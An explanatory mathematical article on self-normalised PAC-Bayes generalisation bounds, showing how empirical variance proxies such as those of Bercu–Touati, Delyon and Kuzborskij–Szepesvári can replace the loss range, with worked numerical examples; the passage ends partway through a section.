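# Self-normalised PAC-Bayes bounds: using empirical variance in place of the loss range

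## PAC-Bayes bounds and the cost of assuming the worst loss

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a learned predictor's error on new data, based on its error on the data it learned from. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over predictors, one fixed before the data arrive and one chosen afterwards. The first doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and the second can be chosen without using Bayes' rule. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s, building on work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson. Interest surged after 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy used one to bound the error of neural networks that read handwritten digits. They obtained bounds between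 0.16 and 0.22 for networks whose actual error was around 0.03 (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). These bounds were loose, but earlier ones for deep networks had been too large to be informative.

Much of the later work has gone into tightening the bounds. The classical versions are loose partly because they scale with the largest possible loss, even when a predictor's actual losses vary little.

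### The learning setting

A learner has n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. On an example z, a predictor h has a loss between 0 and b. Its training loss L̂(h) is the average over the n examples, and its true loss L(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The learner can compute L̂(h), but the quantity of interest is L(h).

Before looking at the data on which it will evaluate the bound, the learner fixes a prior π, a probability distribution over predictors. After looking, it picks a posterior ρ, which may be any distribution at all. To make a prediction it draws a predictor at random from ρ. Write L̂(ρ) and L(ρ) for the averages of L̂(h) and L(h) over that draw; L(ρ) is the Gibbs risk, the quantity to bound. The distance that ρ has moved from π enters through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

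KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ln(ρ(h)/π(h))],

where E_ρ is the average over h drawn from ρ. It is zero when ρ = π and positive otherwise.

Take a linear regression with 20 weights. The prior puts independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 1 around zero on every weight. Training finds a weight vector m, and the posterior puts Gaussian noise of standard deviation s = 0.1 around m. For d weights, Alquier gives the divergence in closed form:

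KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

With weights of about 1.18 each, this comes to 50, of which about 36 comes from shrinking the noise and only 14 from moving the centre. The squared error has no upper limit, so the learner clips it at b = 1. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) recommends clipping also because it keeps outliers from dominating training. The guarantee applies to the regression with noisy weights. It would also apply to the averaged prediction if the loss were convex, but the clipped loss is not convex.

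This model serves as a running example, with n = 10,000 and failure probability δ = 0.05. The KL divergence is 50, the posterior-average training loss is 0.20, and the posterior-average sample variance (the mean squared distance of a predictor's losses from their own average) is 0.01.

### Change of measure and the general template

For a single predictor that the learner picked before seeing any data, the training loss is an ordinary sample average, and classical inequalities keep it near the true loss. Trouble starts when the learner searches. Among very many predictors some will have a low training loss by luck, and the search finds exactly those. With M candidates, a union bound (adding up M small failure probabilities) repairs the guarantee at the price of a term ln M. With real-valued weights M is infinite. The KL divergence then takes over from ln M, by way of the change-of-measure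 inequality: for any function f on predictors and any π and ρ,

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp f(h)].

The proof takes a few lines. Write f as ln(exp f), then multiply and divide by ρ/π inside the logarithm:

E_ρ[f] = E_ρ[ln(ρ/π)] + E_ρ[ln(exp(f)·π/ρ)].

The first term on the right is the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the second term is at most ln E_ρ[exp(f)·π/ρ]. Weighting by π/ρ turns an average over ρ into an average over π, so this bound equals ln E_π[exp f].

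This statement involves no probability over data and holds for every posterior at once. Alquier notes that, for a given f, the posterior with density proportional to π·exp(f) attains equality.

Data come in when f depends on the sample S too. The right-hand side then contains E_π[exp f(h,S)], which is one nonnegative random number, however many predictors there are. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. And since π does not depend on S, the averages over h and over S can change places. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ simultaneously,

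E_ρ[f(h,S)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_π E_S[exp f(h,S)].

This is the general template. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) split the proof of a PAC-Bayes bound into two steps: choosing f, then finding an upper bound for the exponential moment in the last term. They point out that bounded losses and independent examples matter only in the second step. The range of the loss therefore enters the bound only through the exponential moment.

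### Where the range enters

Choose f(h,S) = λ·(L(h) − L̂(h)), with λ a positive number fixed in advance. The standard tool for its exponential moment is Hoeffding's lemma. If X lies in an interval of length b, then for every real λ

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²b²/8).

The difference L(h) − L̂(h) averages n independent terms, each of which contributes with λ/n in place of λ, so the moment is at most exp(λ²b²/(8n)). Put this into the template and divide by λ:

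L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λb²/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The b² in Hoeffding's lemma comes from a worst case. The proof in Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, replaces X with a coin flip between the two ends of the interval that has the same mean. The logarithm of the coin's exponential moment has zero slope at λ = 0, and its curvature is the variance of a coin flip between the same two ends. That variance is at most b²/4, the value for a fair coin, and half of it gives the b²/8 in the lemma. The lemma therefore bounds the losses of every predictor as if they were a fair coin toss between zero and the largest possible loss.

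The best λ balances the last two terms, and would give a penalty of b·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). But that λ depends on the KL divergence, hence on the data, and the proof needed λ beforehand. The problem is a mild one. A guess that is off by a factor of two costs 25 per cent, and a union bound over a grid of values costs only the logarithm of the grid's size. A third remedy, which follows from the kl bound below, does without λ altogether and adds a term ln(2√n). It gives the McAllester-type bound

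L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + b·√(C/(2n)), with C = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ).

McAllester's original theorem has the same form, but its logarithmic terms are somewhat larger. In the running example, ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4000 ≈ 8.3, so C ≈ 58.3 and the penalty is √(58.3/20,000) ≈ 0.054. With 95 per cent confidence, the Gibbs risk is therefore at most 0.254.

This penalty can be written as √(2vC/n), where v = b²/4 takes the place of a variance and is usually called a variance proxy. Here v is 0.25, which is 25 times the sample variance of 0.01. The penalty is therefore five times larger than it would be if the sample variance replaced v.

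The choice of b can loosen the bound even more. If the learner clips the squared error at 10 instead of 1, but no loss in the sample exceeds 1, the training loss stays at 0.20 while the penalty rises from 0.054 to 0.54.

### The kl bound, which adapts to a small mean

A sharper range-based bound measures the gap between training loss and true loss by a divergence instead of a difference. For q and p between 0 and 1, let

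kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the KL divergence between coins with biases q and p. For losses in [0,1], the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors simultaneously:

kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ C/n.

Langford and Seeger first proved this bound with the term ln((n+1)/δ), which Maurer reduced to ln(2√n/δ). The proof follows the same template, with f = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). Maurer showed that the exponential moment of f is at most 2√n, and because kl is convex, the average over ρ can move inside kl. For losses of 0 or 1, Seldin shows that the moment is at least √n whenever the true loss lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there is little left to gain in this step. The bound also applies to losses in [0,b] once they are divided by b.

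Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns the kl bound into the McAllester-type bound above, so the kl bound is always at least as tight. The kl bound cannot be solved for L(ρ) in closed form, but a binary search finds the largest p with kl(0.20‖p) ≤ 58.3/10,000. This gives p ≈ 0.2454, which reduces the penalty from 0.054 to 0.045.

A closed-form relaxation shows where the gain comes from. A refinement of Pinsker's inequality leads to

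L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(2·L̂(ρ)·C/n) + 2C/n.

The training loss has taken the place of the variance proxy. When it is close to zero the square root nearly vanishes, and the penalty shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With a training loss of 0.01 in the running example, the relaxation would give a penalty of 0.022, while McAllester's would stay at 0.054. At the actual training loss of 0.20 the relaxation is no help: it gives 0.060, worse than McAllester's, and it pulls ahead only once the training loss is below about 0.15. For numerical certificates the exact inversion is the one to use. (Alquier prints the relaxation with 2n where Seldin has n. The version with 2n cannot follow from the kl bound, since in the running example it would give 0.040, which is less than the exact inversion.)

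### Two predictors that the range cannot tell apart

The kl bound adapts to the mean of the losses. It does not adapt to their spread. Consider two predictors whose losses have these distributions:

| Loss on an example | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.2 | none | 93.75% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.25% |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Both have a mean loss of 0.20, and both sometimes have a loss of 0 and sometimes a loss of 1. But over 10,000 examples, A's training loss has a standard deviation of 0.004 around its true value, while B's has a standard deviation of 0.001, so B is much easier to assess from a sample. For a given KL divergence and training loss, the bounds so far give both the same penalty.

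According to Seldin, the kl bound ignores variance because of a step in its proof. Maurer's argument covers general losses in [0,1] by comparing them with coin flips of the same mean, and a coin flip has the largest variance that the mean allows. If X lies in [0,1], then X² ≤ X, so a variable with mean μ has variance at most μ − μ², which is the variance of the coin. For a mean of 0.20 that is 0.16. In the running example, the penalty of 0.045 implies that the kl bound behaves as if the variance proxy were about 0.18, the variance of a coin with a bias between 0.20 and 0.245. That is about right for A but about 18 times too large for B. Seldin's extreme case is a loss that equals ½ on every example. Its sample average always equals its mean, but the kl bound still leaves a margin of order 1/√n.

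When the loss only counts mistakes, every predictor's losses are either 0 or 1, like A's, so the mean determines the variance. A bound that uses the variance can be much tighter only when losses take intermediate values, as in regression.

### Bernstein's inequality and the variance nobody knows

For one predictor chosen before the data, an old remedy exists. Let V(h) be the true variance of the loss of h. Bernstein's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ

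L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2·V(h)·ln(1/δ)/n) + b·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The proof has the same structure as before but uses a different estimate of the exponential moment. For a variable Z with mean zero, variance at most ν and values no larger than b, Bernstein's lemma gives E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²ν/(2(1 − bλ/3))) when 0 < λ < 3/b. For small λ this is close to exp(λ²ν/2), so the variance replaces Hoeffding's b²/4. The range still appears in the denominator, but it affects only the final term of the bound, which shrinks like 1/n. If the learner had fixed predictor B in advance, Bernstein's inequality would allow a gap of 0.0025 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, compared with 0.0122 under Hoeffding's.

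A bound that uses the variance must still include a term of order b/n. McAllester considers the best possible case, a rule whose sample variance is exactly zero. Even then, there may be outliers that happened not to appear in the sample. Their probability can be of order (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n, where ln(1/π(h)) is the KL divergence for a posterior concentrated on the single rule h, and each outlier can have a loss as large as b. McAllester concludes that variance can improve the bounds only to a limited extent, because a bound that doesn't use variance is already within a factor of two of the zero-variance bound.

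That factor applies to the whole bound, including the training loss, so it obscures how much the penalty itself changes. If one could simply put V = 0.01 into Bernstein's inequality for the running example and replace ln(1/δ) by C, the penalty would be about 0.013, less than a third of the kl bound's 0.045. The bound on the Gibbs risk would only fall from 0.245 to 0.213. Whether that is a large gain depends on whether one cares about the risk itself or the gap between training and true loss.

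We cannot yet substitute the variance for the loss range, because V(h) depends on the unknown distribution, just as L(h) does, and the learner can compute only the sample variance. The sample variance can be far too low, which would make the bound too small. Four fifths of predictor B's variance comes from the 1.25 per cent of examples on which it has a loss of 1. A sample of 100 has a 28 per cent chance of containing no such example, and its variance will then typically be near 0.002, a fifth of the true value. The training loss will also be a little too low.

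Searching over predictors makes this worse, because the learner disproportionately prefers those whose bad examples are missing from the sample. Bernstein's inequality does not apply to a predictor selected this way, since it requires h to be chosen without the data. Change of measure can account for the search by including a KL divergence term in the bound, but the bound would still depend on V(h), which the learner cannot compute.

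## Self-normalisation for a single fixed predictor

The unknown variance is a problem even for a single predictor h that the learner fixed before seeing any data. To judge how far a sample average may lie from the true mean, one would like to divide the error by σ/√n, but the standard deviation σ is usually unknown. In 1908 William Gosset, publishing as "Student", used the sample's standard deviation instead. The resulting ratio, the t-statistic, is the classic example of self-normalisation.

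Write ℓ_i for the loss of h on example i, and X_i = L(h) − ℓ_i for the amount by which that loss falls short of its mean. The sum A = X_1 + … + X_n equals n(L(h) − L̂(h)), so it is large and positive exactly when the training loss is misleadingly low. Let B² = X_1² + … + X_n². As de la Peña, Klass and Lai (2007), in *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes*, point out, the t-statistic depends on the data only through A/B. Up to its sign,

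T = (A/B) / √((n − (A/B)²)/(n − 1)).

If one X_i is far larger in absolute value than the rest, it dominates both A and B, so A/B is close to 1 or −1. With the fixed denominator σ√n, the same outlier could make the ratio arbitrarily large. A self-normalised inequality bounds the probability that a ratio with a random denominator is large. Because outliers inflate both the numerator and the denominator, it often needs no assumptions about extreme values.

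### Canonical pairs

The theory of de la Peña and colleagues rests on one condition. Random variables A and B, with B nonnegative, form a canonical pair if

E[exp(λA − λ²B²/2)] ≤ 1 for every real λ.

A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ forms a canonical pair with the constant B = σ, and the condition holds with equality. By Hoeffding's lemma, the pair (X − E[X], b/2) is also canonical for any X in an interval of length b. Range-based bounds use a constant B that covers the worst case, which self-normalised bounds replace with a B that varies with the data.

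The simplest random choice is B = |X|, and it works whenever X is symmetric around zero. In that case X and −X are equally likely, so one can average over the two signs:

E[exp(λX − λ²X²/2)] = E[cosh(λX)·exp(−λ²X²/2)] ≤ 1,

because cosh(u), the average of exp(u) and exp(−u), is at most exp(u²/2). Chugg and Ramdas (2026), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, stress that X needs no finite moments here, not even a mean.

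Losses are seldom symmetric around their mean, and for skewed losses B = |X| can fail badly. For example, suppose a predictor has a loss of 1 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest. A sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example with loss 1. In that case every X_i is 0.01, so A = 1 and B = √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. The ratio A/B is then 10, which a standard normal variable essentially never reaches.

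Bercu and Touati (2007), in *Exponential inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications*, proved that the inequality for symmetric variables also holds for many skewed variables, but only for λ of one sign. For a predictor that makes mistakes less than half the time, that sign bounds the probability that the training loss is far above the expected loss, whereas a learner needs to bound the probability that it is far below.

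### The Bercu–Touati lemma

The remedy is to add the expected square to the observed one. If X has mean zero and finite variance, then for every real η

E[exp(ηX − (η²/2)(X² + E[X²]))] ≤ 1.

In the earlier case where the sample contains no bad examples, B² increases by 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99 to 1.00, so A/B drops from 10 to 1.

The proof needs one inequality about numbers: for every real x,

exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2.

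To check it, take logarithms, which is safe because the right-hand side equals ½(1 + x)² + ½ and is therefore positive. Let g(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) − x + x²/2. Then g(0) = 0, and differentiation gives

g′(x) = x·(x²/2 + x/2 + 1)/(1 + x + x²/2).

The quadratic in the numerator is ½(x + ½)² + 7/8, which is also positive. So g decreases until x = 0, increases afterwards, and is never negative.

Now put x = ηX and take means. The linear term vanishes because X has mean zero, which leaves

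E[exp(ηX − η²X²/2)] ≤ 1 + η²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp(η²E[X²]/2).

The last step is 1 + u ≤ exp(u). Dividing by the right-hand side, which is a constant, proves the lemma.

The proof does not require the loss to have an upper bound. The mean of exp(ηX) can be infinite when X has heavy tails, but the mean of exp(ηX − η²X²/2) is always finite, because exp(x − x²/2) never exceeds √e ≈ 1.65. Bercu and Touati proved the same result differently. Let G(η) be the mean of exp(ηX − η²X²/2). Jensen's inequality gives G(η) ≥ exp(−η²E[X²]/2) ≥ 1 − η²E[X²]/2, and the cosh inequality gives G(η) + G(−η) ≤ 2. Applying the lower bound to G(−η) then gives G(η) ≤ 1 + η²E[X²]/2.

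Bernstein-type arguments leave X² out of the exponent and keep only its mean. The price is a pair of conditions. If |X| ≤ C and |λ| ≤ 1/C, then

E[exp(λX − (e − 2)λ²E[X²])] ≤ 1.

Without a cap on λ this would be false. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales*, describe the observed square as the price of dropping both conditions. (They print ½ where e − 2 ≈ 0.72 stands above, which is too small. If X is 0.99 with probability 0.01 and −0.01 otherwise, the mean of exp(X) is 1.0071, while exp(E[X²]/2) is only 1.0050.)

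### Delyon's weights

The quantity X² + E[X²] has mean 2E[X²], twice what a normal variable would need. That factor of two comes from the proof, and most of it is avoidable. Suppose that for some weights a and b

exp(x − ax²/2) ≤ 1 + x + bx²/2 for every real x.

The same argument then gives a canonical pair with B² = aX² + bE[X²]. For small x the left-hand side expands to

1 + x + (1 − a)x²/2 + (1 − 3a)x³/6 + …,

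so b must be at least 1 − a, and the two weights cannot add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the quadratic terms cancel and the cubic term decides. It changes sign with x, so it has to vanish, which forces a = 1/3 and b = 2/3.

These are the weights that Delyon (2009), in *Exponential inequalities for sums of weakly dependent variables*, found. They do satisfy the inequality for all x and not only for small ones. With g(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/3) − x + x²/6, nearly everything cancels in the derivative:

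g′(x) = (x³/9)/(1 + x + x²/3).

The denominator is always positive, so g again has its minimum at zero. Hence, for every real η,

E[exp(ηX − (η²/2)(X²/3 + 2E[X²]/3))] ≤ 1.

The variance proxy now has mean E[X²], so on average it is no larger than for a normal variable. Chugg and Ramdas list it among the standard proxies for variables assumed only to have finite variance.

*New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales* (Bercu and Touati, 2018; the same Bercu but a different Touati) gives a suitable b for every a above 1/8, with Delyon's weights as one case. For instance, it allows equal weights of 9/16 instead of 1. When the observed and expected squares differ systematically, other weights can give a tighter bound than Delyon's. The paper includes a random growth model in which putting three times as much weight on the expected square as on the observed one does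 slightly better. This method always leaves some of the unknown variance in the bound, because b must stay above ½. At b = ½ the right-hand side is (1 + x/2)², which is zero at x = −2 and so cannot bound an exponential, which is always positive.

### From one loss to n losses

For independent losses the step from one to n is multiplication, since the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. Each factor is at most 1, so

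E[exp(η(X_1 + … + X_n) − (η²/2)·n·w)] ≤ 1,

where w = (1/3)·(1/n)·Σ(ℓ_i − L(h))² + (2/3)·V(h).

The argument holds without full independence if each X_i has mean zero given the earlier examples and conditional variances replace V(h).

For an η > 0 fixed in advance, Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ηw/2 + ln(1/δ)/(ηn).

This is a semi-empirical bound, because w mixes sample quantities with the unknown L(h) and V(h).

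Predictor B's losses have mean 0.20 and variance 0.01. A correct guess of the variance gives η = 0.245, the best value for w = 0.01 with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the observed spread matches the true variance, the penalty is 0.0024, just below Bernstein's. If the observed spread is 0.015, the penalty rises only to 0.0027.

### Why η cannot follow the data

η must be chosen before w is computed. The best value, √(2·ln(1/δ)/(nw)), would reduce the penalty to √(2w·ln(1/δ)/n), but it depends on w. For each fixed η, the bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, and this set can change with η. If η is chosen after seeing the data, the sample must avoid all of these sets to guarantee the bound, and the probability of landing in at least one of them may be far larger than δ.

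De la Peña and colleagues make this point using the canonical condition. The exponent λA − λ²B²/2 is largest at λ = A/B². Substituting that value inside the mean would turn the condition into E[exp(A²/(2B²))] ≤ 1. The exponential of a nonnegative number is at least 1, so this could hold only if A were always zero.

A random walk shows how the optimised bound can fail. Let a fair coin move a walker one step up or down, and stop the walk when its position first reaches 3√t after t steps, or after N steps at the latest. Let A be the final position and B² the number of steps taken. This is a canonical pair, because stopping early cannot raise the mean of the exponential above 1. If the optimised bound were valid, A/B would reach 3 with probability at most exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, an endless walk reaches 3√t with probability 1, so for large N the probability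 is close to 1. A fixed sample size rules out this kind of stopping, but even then no proof of the bound can rely on the canonical condition alone, because it would also apply to the stopped walk.

One legitimate way out is to name a level y for the variance proxy in advance. Then η = x/y is a fixed number, and

P(A ≥ x and nw ≤ y) ≤ exp(−x²/(2y)).

Both Bercu–Touati papers state their main results in this form. The result gives no protection when the proxy turns out larger than y.

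Two tail bounds from a book by de la Peña, Lai and Shao avoid naming a level. For any canonical pair and any t > 0,

P(|A| ≥ t·√(B² + (E[B])²)) ≤ √2·exp(−t²/4).

And for any y > 0 fixed in advance and any t ≥ √2,

P(|A| ≥ t·√((B² + y)(1 + ½·ln(1 + B²/y)))) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

The proofs of both bounds average the canonical inequality over a normal distribution of λ values instead of picking one. The first bound has a weaker exponent, t²/4 instead of t²/2, and depends on the unknown E[B]. The second keeps the full exponent but introduces a logarithm and the constant y, which acts as a lower limit on the variance proxy.

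### A variance proxy for any function of the sample

So far A has been a sum of independent terms. Some estimates of a loss are not, such as a weighted average whose weights are themselves random and sit in the denominator. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, found a canonical pair that covers any function f(S) of n independent examples Z_1, …, Z_n, with no bound on f. Let S^(k) be the sample with its k-th example replaced by a fresh draw from the same distribution. Their semi-empirical Efron–Stein variance proxy is

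V_ES = Σ_k E[(f(S) − f(S^(k)))² | Z_1, …, Z_k].

Each term measures how much f changes when one example changes. The conditioning fixes the first k examples at their observed values and averages over the later ones and the fresh draw. The proxy can therefore depend on the order of the examples, though it does not when f is a plain average.

The variance proxy is named after the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of f(S) by the mean of a similar sum. That older sum counts only positive differences and conditions on the whole sample. According to Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, tail bounds built on that sum require control over its moments, typically through bounded losses, whereas their version needs only independence.

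We can show that Δ = f(S) − E[f(S)] and √V_ES form a canonical pair by revealing the examples one at a time. Let E_k be the expectation conditional on the first k examples, and let D_k = E_k[f(S)] − E_(k−1)[f(S)] be the change in the conditional mean of f(S) when example k is revealed. The D_k sum to Δ, which is the Doob martingale decomposition. Let S^(k) be S with example k replaced by a fresh draw. Since f(S^(k)) does not depend on the original example k, E_(k−1)[f(S)] = E_k[f(S^(k))]. With d_k = f(S) − f(S^(k)), this gives D_k = E_k[d_k], while the k-th term of V_ES is E_k[d_k²].

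By Jensen's inequality,

exp(λE_k[d_k] − λ²E_k[d_k²]/2) ≤ E_k[exp(λd_k − λ²d_k²/2)].

Given all the other examples, Z_k and its replacement have the same distribution, so d_k and −d_k do too. As in the symmetric case, the right-hand side therefore has mean at most 1 given the first k − 1 examples, by the cosh inequality. Removing the factors one by one, from the last example to the first, completes the proof.

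For the training loss of a fixed predictor the proxy has a simple form. Replacing one example changes L̂(h) by (ℓ_k − ℓ′_k)/n, where ℓ′_k is the loss on the fresh draw. Write the difference as (ℓ_k − L(h)) − (ℓ′_k − L(h)), square it and average over ℓ′_k. The cross term vanishes, and

V_ES = (1/n²)·Σ_k [(ℓ_k − L(h))² + V(h)].

Up to the scaling by n², this is the Bercu–Touati proxy with both weights equal to 1. The expected square is the spread of the fresh draw that the proof introduces for symmetry, though it first looked like a correction for skewed losses. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári then replace both squared deviations with squared losses, which simplifies the proxy but makes it much larger when the mean is large compared with the spread. For predictor B, the second moment is 0.05 and the variance is 0.01, so the proxy grows fivefold and the penalty more than doubles.

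Combined with the second tail bound, the canonical pair gives their main result for a single function. With probability at least 1 − exp(−x),

|Δ| ≤ √(2(V_ES + y)(1 + ½·ln(1 + V_ES/y))·x).

Rivasplata (2020), in *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári*, reworked the proof and settled some details. The original paper omits the square root in the second tail bound, and Rivasplata restores it. A change of units confirms the correction. If all losses double, A and B double and y should quadruple, and the probability stays the same only with the root. The original also requires x ≥ 2, but x ≥ 1 is enough, since x = t²/2 and t ≥ √2. At δ = 0.05, x is about 3, so both conditions hold.

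Even x ≥ 1 is there only to make the formula tidier. An intermediate line of the proof contains a sharper inequality that holds for every x > 0:

|Δ| ≤ √((V_ES + y)(2x + ln(1 + V_ES/y))).

The difference is noticeable in the table, which gives the penalties for predictor B at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 in the typical case where the observed spread equals the true variance.

| Bound | Penalty |
|---|---|
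| Hoeffding | 0.0122 |
| Scale-free version, from the first tail bound | 0.0073 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, y = 1/n² | 0.0066 |
| Sharper intermediate inequality, y = 1/n² | 0.0048 |
| The same with Delyon's weights | 0.0033 |
| Bernstein | 0.0025 |
| Delyon's weights, η fixed at 0.245 | 0.0024 |

The last row depends on a good guess of the variance before the data arrive. Without one, Delyon's weights and the logarithm still give a penalty about a quarter of Hoeffding's. For a plain average, they also give a smaller penalty than the Efron–Stein proxy, which is advantageous for functions that don't split into a sum. The learner can compute only the Hoeffding row, because all the others contain V(h). Removing V(h) requires a further inequality that bounds the true variance by the observed one.

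## From one predictor to every posterior at once

The self-normalised bounds so far cover a predictor fixed before the data arrive. A bound for a learned predictor also needs a KL divergence term, which comes from a change of measure, just as in the range-based bounds. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári gave the first such proof that also solves the problem of choosing λ.

### Change of measure with the variance in the exponent

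For a predictor h, let Δ(h) = L(h) − L̂(h), and let V_ES(h) be the Efron–Stein variance proxy of its training loss:

V_ES(h) = (1/n²)·Σ_k [(ℓ_k − L(h))² + V(h)].

For each fixed h, Δ(h) and √V_ES(h) form a canonical pair. So for any real λ, the exponential of f(h) = λΔ(h) − λ²V_ES(h)/2 has mean at most 1. Now put this f into the change-of-measure inequality. Because f is linear in both Δ(h) and V_ES(h), averaging over ρ simply turns them into their posterior averages, Δ(ρ) and V_ES(ρ):

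λΔ(ρ) − λ²V_ES(ρ)/2 ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln M(λ),

where M(λ) = E_π[exp(λΔ(h) − λ²V_ES(h)/2)].

As in the general template, M(λ) does not involve ρ, and its mean over samples is at most 1.

Markov's inequality would now give a valid bound for one λ fixed in advance, but the best λ again depends on the data.

### Averaging over λ

Instead of picking one λ, average over all of them. Exponentiate both sides of the inequality, multiply by the density of a normal distribution for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/y, and integrate over the whole real line. The number y > 0 must not depend on the data. On the left this is a standard Gaussian integral, and the result is

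y/√(V_ES(ρ) + y²) · exp(Δ(ρ)²/(2(V_ES(ρ) + y²)) − KL(ρ‖π)) ≤ M.

Here M is the Gaussian average of M(λ). It is nonnegative, its mean is at most 1, and it still does not involve ρ. By Markov's inequality M is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and solving for Δ(ρ) gives, for all posteriors simultaneously,

|Δ(ρ)| ≤ √(2(V_ES(ρ) + y²)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln(1 + V_ES(ρ)/y²))).

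This is the central bound, and it covers both signs of Δ(ρ) without a union bound because the normal distribution over λ includes negative values. When KL(ρ‖π) = 0, it reduces to the previous section's sharper inequality for a single function, with y² in place of y.

The integral runs over all real λ, so the exponential inequality must hold for every real λ, which the canonical condition guarantees. Bernstein-type inequalities hold only for a limited range of λ, and Kuzborskij and Szepesvári point out that integrating over a truncated Gaussian would add error terms. Earlier PAC-Bayes work on variance therefore used a union bound over a grid of λ values.

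Their printed Theorem 3 differs from the bound above in two ways. It has y where the proof has y², which is only a change of name. It also multiplies the logarithm by x = ln(1/δ):

|Δ(ρ)| ≤ √(2(V_ES(ρ) + y)(KL(ρ‖π) + x + (x/2)·ln(1 + V_ES(ρ)/y))), for x ≥ 2.

The extra x comes from the same unnecessary step as in their single-function bound, so the printed theorem is correct but looser than it needs to be.

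Haddouche and Guedj note that the theorem also covers only one learning rule at a time. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári fix a map from samples to posteriors and insert that posterior before taking the mean. Taking the mean of M instead removes this restriction without changing the rest of the proof.

### What y does

The constant y keeps the variance proxy at or above y² and sets the size of the logarithm. A smaller y lowers this minimum but spreads the normal distribution over a wider range of λ, so less of its mass lies near the best value. The logarithm, ½·ln(1 + V_ES(ρ)/y²), measures that loss. It is the log of the ratio of the normal distribution's original standard deviation, 1/y, to its standard deviation after multiplication by the exponential, 1/√(V_ES(ρ) + y²).

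For losses in [0,1], V_ES(ρ) is at most 1/n. Setting y = 1/n makes the floor 1/n², which is usually far below the proxy, and keeps the logarithmic term to at most ½·ln(1 + n). At n = 10,000, this term adds at most 4.6 to a KL divergence of 50.

In the running example, suppose that the unknown true variance equals the sample variance of 0.01. The two halves of the proxy then add up to 0.02/n, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, if one neglects the small difference between L(h) and L̂(h) inside the square. The logarithmic term is ½·ln 201 ≈ 2.65, and the penalty is

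√(2 × 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ × (50 + 3.00 + 2.65)) ≈ 0.015.

The printed theorem gives 0.0157. The unnecessary factor x matters less here than it did for a single predictor, because the KL divergence is larger than the logarithm with or without the factor.

It is much safer to choose y too small than too large:

| y | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.104 |
| 1/n | 0.0150 |
| 1/n² | 0.0161 |
| Best possible | 0.0149 |

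At y = 1/√n the floor is fifty times the proxy, and the bound is worse than McAllester's 0.054. At y = 1/n², ten thousand times smaller than 1/n, the penalty rises by only 8 per cent. Setting y too high therefore does more harm than setting it too low, which affects one of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's own corollaries. For losses in [0,1] they replace the proxy by 1/n and set y² = 1/n, which replaces the ln(2√n) term of the classical bounds with a constant. In the running example this gives a penalty of 0.147, nearly three times McAllester's, although they describe the loss in the multiplicative constant as slight.

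A second version of the theorem has no y at all. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Δ(ρ)| ≤ √(2(E[V_ES(ρ)] + V_ES(ρ))(KL(ρ‖π) + 2·ln(2/δ))).

The expectation is over samples and over the posterior that the learning rule would produce on each sample, so this version applies to one rule at a time. Its proof sets y² equal to the expected proxy and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to remove the factor in front of the exponential. The bound does not depend on the units of the loss, but it doubles the variance proxy. If the observed and expected proxies are equal, the penalty in the running example is 0.021.

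### Centred or squared losses

The penalty of 0.015 is a third of the kl bound's 0.045, but a learner cannot compute it from the data because the proxy contains V(h) and L(h). The calculation assumed a true variance of 0.01. If the variance were 0.05, the proxy would triple and the penalty would be 0.026.

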